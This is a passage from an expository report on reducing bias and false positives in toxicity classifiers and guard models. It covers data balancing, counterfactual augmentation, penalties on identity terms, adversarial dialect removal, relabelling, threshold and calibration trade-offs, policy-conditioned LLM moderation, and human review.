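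Another way of balancing the data made false positives more common. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) trained classifiers on 100,000 comments that mention an identity group and 100,000 that don't, with half of each set toxic. In their best network, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 11% for comments that mention a group and from 1% to 6% for other comments. Although both rates rose, the researchers count the result as a reduction in bias because the ratio between them fell. Only 8% of the original data was toxic, so training on the balanced set made the network more likely to label any comment toxic.

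Reichert and colleagues also tested this network on 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity group, and assumed all the tweets were harmless. Perspective flagged 10.3% of them, including one in memory of Holocaust victims, and the new network flagged 6.9%, including good wishes for Ramadan. The comparison does not show how much toxic text each system would catch at the same settings. The data included each member's party, but the researchers did not compare flag rates by party.

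### Swapping the group named

Developers can also copy training comments and change the group they mention. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, did this with 160,000 Wikipedia comments, giving each copy the same label as the original. They compared it with two alternatives. One replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, so the model could see that a comment named a group but not which one. The other added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises,

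J + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|

where J is the usual error, g(x) the model's sum for a comment before σ turns it into a score, x′ the comment with another group swapped in, and λ the strength of the penalty.

The table shows how much scores for harmless comments changed, on average, when the researchers swapped the group. It gives separate figures for 35 terms used in training and for terms held back from it. The last two columns are scores for single sentences.

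| Method | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-back terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Penalty (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Training on swapped copies helped little. Replacing identity terms with a placeholder made the classifier treat all the groups equally, but it also made "Some people are straight" look toxic. The penalty worked best, though mainly for the terms on its list. A developer who lists only religions and sexual orientations would therefore probably see little improvement for political parties.

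Keeping the label when one identity term is swapped for another is also wrong for some comments. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. A model trained to score the two alike must either miss the insult or wrongly flag the other comment.

A related method makes small edits that change a post's label, for example by turning a sexist post into a harmless one. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found that training on these edited posts often increases false positives. On tweets containing gendered words, their sexism classifier's false positive rate rose from 16% to 37%, while the share of sexist tweets it missed fell from 64% to 33%. This is probably because many of the edits replace the identity word. If "Women can't drive" becomes "Beginners can't drive", only the word "women" has changed, so the model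 learns to treat that word as a sign of sexism.

Other edits, such as adding a negation, leave the identity word in both versions. In hate speech detection, Sen and colleagues found that mixing the two kinds of edit reduced the bias without lowering the F1 score.

### Penalising reliance on identity terms

A developer can also leave the data alone and penalise a model for relying on identity terms. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, estimated each word's importance φ(w) by hiding the word and recording how much the hate score fell. They repeated this with different neighbouring words, so that φ(w) would measure the effect of the word itself and not of the phrase around it. Training then minimised

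L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

where L′ is the usual error, the sum covers the identity terms in a post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still use a phrase that combines an identity term with an insult.

The researchers trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They measured false positives on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained identity terms, assuming that none was hateful.

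| Model | Hateful Gab posts caught | Share of flags on Gab that were right | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% | 69.9% | 22.2% |
| Identity terms deleted | 60.1% | 67.6% | 10.2% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 70.2% | 16.8% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 64.3% | 9.9% |

Deleting the identity terms and applying the strong penalty reduced errors on news articles about equally, but deletion missed more hate. The table's figures imply that the strong penalty raised the number of harmless Gab test posts wrongly flagged from roughly 107 to 143, out of 1,214. The weak penalty avoided that increase and still achieved over two fifths of the strong penalty's improvement on news.

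The penalty also changed which other words mattered. "Poisoned" and "blamed" became more important, which makes sense for hate speech, but so did "stayed" and "alive", so the model may have replaced some accidental cues with others.

### Removing dialect with an adversary

A list of words cannot capture a dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead set two networks against each other. An encoder turns each tweet into an embedding, from which a classifier predicts toxicity and a second network, the adversary, predicts whether the tweet is in African American English (AAE). Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the encoder and classifier to minimise

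α · (error on toxicity) + (1 − α) · (distance of the adversary's answer from 0.5)

An output of 0.5 means the adversary is guessing. If the adversary cannot do better than guessing, the classifier has no usable information about dialect either. The researchers set α to 0.05.

On the larger of the two tweet collections discussed earlier, the share of inoffensive AAE tweets that the classifier flagged as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On the smaller collection, the false positive rate for AAE tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues note that annotators had marked 97% of that collection's AAE tweets as toxic. The test therefore had only 49 harmless AAE tweets, and the rise amounts to about two of them. But the model trained on this collection also showed no improvement on a separate sample of 20,000 AAE tweets. When nearly every AAE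 tweet is labeled toxic, an encoder can hardly remove information about dialect without also removing information about toxicity.

Even in the successful case, much of the dialect information remained. The adversary's accuracy fell by no more than about 10 points on either collection, and further training sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy on toxicity.

### Correcting the labels

The methods described so far keep the annotators' labels, except for the labels on edited copies. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared such methods with changing the labels themselves. In one method, the researchers trained the classifier together with a simple model that was given only the suspected source of bias, such as the estimated dialect. The simple model could account for whatever dialect predicted, which encouraged the full classifier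 to learn from other evidence. The researchers then discarded the simple model. In another method, they trained only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a classifier, because easy examples often contain superficial cues.

As an alternative, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite toxic-labelled AAE tweets in White-aligned English. If a classifier classified the new version as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. The table shows the false positive rate on AAE tweets and how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had stated their race.

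| Method | FPR on AAE tweets | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling worked best. It lowered F1 by 0.7 points, though that drop may not be real, because the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. It still left a large gap between Black and white authors. The researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them, so about one in six changes may be wrong. They warn against using GPT-3 for relabelling in practice and recommend hiring annotators who speak the dialect.

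Training a classifier with a second model that saw only swear words cut the false positive rate on tweets with swear words from 65% to 44%. But it lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7% and raised the average false positive rate on tweets with identity terms from 10% to 14%. Training on only the hardest third of the examples lowered the identity-term rate to 6% without reducing accuracy.

These figures come from classifiers that are small and old by the standards of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how much today's guard models would improve. But the idea of balancing harmful examples with similar harmless ones is still in use. The Qwen Team and Schwarz both used matched training pairs, though Qwen3Guard still wrongly flagged harmless prompts about politics.

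The corresponding remedy for filters based on CLIP is to remove a direction from the embeddings. If d is a vector of length 1 that points from ordinary street scenes towards protests, then

u′ = u − (u · d) d

is the embedding u without its protest component. This requires no new training. It also removes evidence that a filter may need, for instance to recognise an attack on protesters, and any traces of protest in other directions remain.

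### What a lower weight misses

All these remedies make a classifier rely less on an identity term, but some real attacks can't be recognised without it. Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word, starting from −2.2. An identity term adds 2.5, and other words add or subtract the amounts in the table. The classifier flags a comment if the sum is above zero, which means a score above 0.5. A developer then lowers the identity term's weight to 1.0.

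| Comments that mention the group | Number | Other words | Sum, weight 2.5 | Sum, weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with insults | 140 | +4.0 | 4.3, flagged | 2.8, flagged |
| Openly hostile attacks without insults | 20 | +1.5 | 1.8, flagged | 0.3, flagged |
| Veiled attacks | 40 | +0.5 | 0.8, flagged | −0.7, passed |
| Heated but harmless | 40 | +1.5 | 1.8, flagged | 0.3, flagged |
| Blunt but harmless | 120 | +0.5 | 0.8, flagged | −0.7, passed |
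| Calm and harmless | 640 | −1.0 | −0.7, passed | −2.2, passed |

The false positive rate falls from 160 out of 800 (20%) to 40 out of 800 (5%), but the classifier now misses 40 out of 200 attacks (20%), up from zero. The change spares three harmless comments for every attack it lets through, so it is worthwhile if missing an attack does less than three times as much damage as a wrongful removal. No weight can separate the veiled attacks from the blunt comments, because their other words add the same amount to the score.

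Garg and colleagues found this loss in practice. Among toxic comments with identity terms, their model with the strongest penalty misclassified 83 that the original model had classified correctly, and corrected only 20 of the original's mistakes. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, the toxicity could depend on which group the comment named. The penalised model was better at recognising harmless comments, as intended.

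### Thresholds and calibrated scores

A site that buys scores from someone else can change its threshold, even though it can't change the model's weights. In the example above, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.82 for comments with the identity term produces the same decisions as lowering the weight. Raising it for all comments would also let through attacks on other people. A separate threshold needs no retraining, but it relies on a word list, so it doesn't help with comments that discuss a group without naming it.

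Separate thresholds raise a question of fairness. One reasonable demand is that the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks should both be the same across groups mentioned in comments. Another is that scores should be *calibrated* for each group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) explains this as requiring predictions to match the actual risk. For a toxicity classifier, 70% of comments scored 0.7 should be toxic, whichever group they mention. These demands generally conflict if groups attract different rates of abuse.

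In the comments that Borkan and colleagues released, 28% of those mentioning gay people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Suppose that, in both groups, a classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments and 80% of the comments it flags are toxic. Among 1,000 comments mentioning gay people, it catches 224 of the 280 toxic ones and wrongly flags 56 of the 720 harmless ones, or 7.8%. Among 1,000 comments from the full set, it catches 64 of the 80 toxic ones and wrongly flags 16 of the 920 harmless ones, or 1.7%.

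*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of scores that predict reoffending, gives the general formula

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

where p is the share of toxic comments, PPV the share of flags that are right, and FNR the share of toxic comments missed. If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless every flag is right or the classifier catches nothing.

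A similar result holds for the scores themselves. *Calibration* makes the average score in each group equal its share of toxic comments, p. Suppose that toxic comments have the same average score x in both groups, and harmless comments the same average score y. Then

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

must hold for both p = 0.28 and p = 0.08. Subtracting one equation from the other gives x − y = 1, so x = 1 and y = 0. Only a perfect classifier can meet both demands. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) works out this conflict between calibration and equal average scores in more general terms.

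A more accurate classifier would reduce the conflict. If it caught 95% of toxic comments and 95% of its flags were right, the false positive rates in the example would be 1.9% and 0.4%, a gap of 1.5 points instead of 6. Until classifiers are that accurate, the choice should depend on how the site uses the scores. Calibrated scores are useful for deciding which comments a moderator should read first. For automatic removal, the false positive rate matters more, because a harmless comment about gay people is no more harmful when other comments on the subject are abusive.

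A "controversial" label, like Qwen3Guard's, amounts to two thresholds, with the customer deciding what to do with the content between them. The label is most useful if a person reviews that content. If the customer blocks all of it, as in Qwen3Guard's strict mode, the label changes nothing for the people who wrote the content.

### Giving the model a written policy

A company that moderates with a language model can write down what it forbids instead of relying on whatever the model learned to classify as toxic. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested whether models follow such instructions, using three criteria. The appearance criterion forbids severe, repeated or dominant sensitive language but allows mild or passing uses. The intention criterion forbids expressing or encouraging an intention to do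 harm. The demonstration criterion forbids practical instructions for causing harm but allows requests for them.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and two older open models on four collections of text, asking about each criterion separately. To get the correct answers, they had GPT-4.1 rate each text on six features, such as vulgar wording and practical detail, then applied fixed rules to the ratings. On a sample of 200 texts, these answers matched the majority view of five human annotators in 82–98% of cases, depending on the criterion.

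On comments from news sites, the models applied the appearance criterion correctly only 57–63% of the time, mostly because they flagged language that the criterion allows. In one of the collections, at least one model flagged "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day".

The hardest test used chatbot conversations that should be labeled differently under the intention and demonstration criteria. The models got both labels right in only 6–17% of these cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. They often gave the same label under both criteria. Llama 3.1, for example, judged "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" unsafe under both, although the question contains no instructions and is therefore safe under the demonstration criterion.

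Zhang and colleagues conclude that models sometimes fall back on "broad safety heuristics" instead of applying the stated criterion. They base this on requests for harmful procedures and did not test whether it also happens with harmless mentions of politics or identity. Blocking the question about murder was an error because it didn't follow the policy, but the block may still be sensible, since many companies would want it.

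Some of the models' apparent misses are debatable too. One comment argued that multiculturalism doesn't work and that people should have "stayed put". The fixed rules marked it as unsafe, but at least one model passed it. The written criterion forbids expressing or encouraging an intention to do harm. The comment is hostile to immigration but doesn't clearly do either, so the researchers' rules may have been broader than the policy.

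To help tell whether a model flags political posts because of a rule or a learned association, an auditor could give it the same harmless posts about protests twice, once with a policy that forbids political content and once with a policy that allows it. A model that follows its instructions would flag the posts only under the first policy. If it also flagged them under the second, a learned association would be the likelier explanation.

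### Context, intent and human review

Many written policies depend on why someone posted something. Instagram, for instance, may allow hate speech that a user shares to challenge it, but asks the user to make that intention clear. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, reviewed 42 datasets of online abuse and found that only 20 mentioned intent in their annotation guidelines. Only 15 gave annotators any context, such as the rest of the conversation, so a classifier trained on any of the other 27 learns from labels that people chose without knowing what a comment was replying to.

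Context could separate the veiled attacks from the blunt comments in the worked example. "They should go back where they came from" is an attack in an argument about refugees but harmless in a discussion of lost parcels. Wang and colleagues recommend letting models retrieve earlier messages and the platform's rules before classifying a comment. They acknowledge that more context raises privacy concerns and that annotators may interpret it differently. Context can also introduce bias, since models flagged more harmless comments when the context identified the writer as a politician or a Republican. A safer first step would be to supply the conversation but not the speaker's identity.

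Another option, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is for platforms to ask users their purpose before they post certain kinds of content. The answers would give moderators some evidence of intent, but abusers can lie, and people who often write about their own identity might be asked more often than others.

Human review is the most direct way to handle comments that a classifier can't separate. In the worked example, suppose the site keeps the weight at 2.5, automatically removes comments with a sum above 1.5, and sends those between 0 and 1.5 to moderators. The moderators see the 40 veiled attacks and 120 harmless blunt comments. If they judge 90% of each group correctly, they remove 36 of the attacks and 12 of the blunt comments. The false positive rate is then 6.5% and the share of missed attacks is 2%, much better than either weight achieves alone.

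This approach requires 160 reviews for every 1,000 comments that mention the group. A million such comments would need 160,000 reviews, or about 1,300 hours of work at 30 seconds each. The site could reduce this work by reviewing a narrower range of scores, but more of the difficult comments would then be decided automatically.

Moderators also make systematic mistakes, particularly with a dialect they don't know. Telling them a post's likely dialect may make them less likely to call the post offensive, as it did with the annotators in Sap and colleagues' study. Coworkers who speak the dialect could also help them.

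Wang and colleagues also recommend using reports from ordinary users and feeding moderators' decisions back into training. They cite X's Community Notes, where users add context to posts. They did not measure how either proposal affects wrongful flags. Organised groups can mass-report a political opponent's harmless posts. If the platform trains on those reports without checking them, the next classifier could learn to treat the opponent's name as a sign of abuse.
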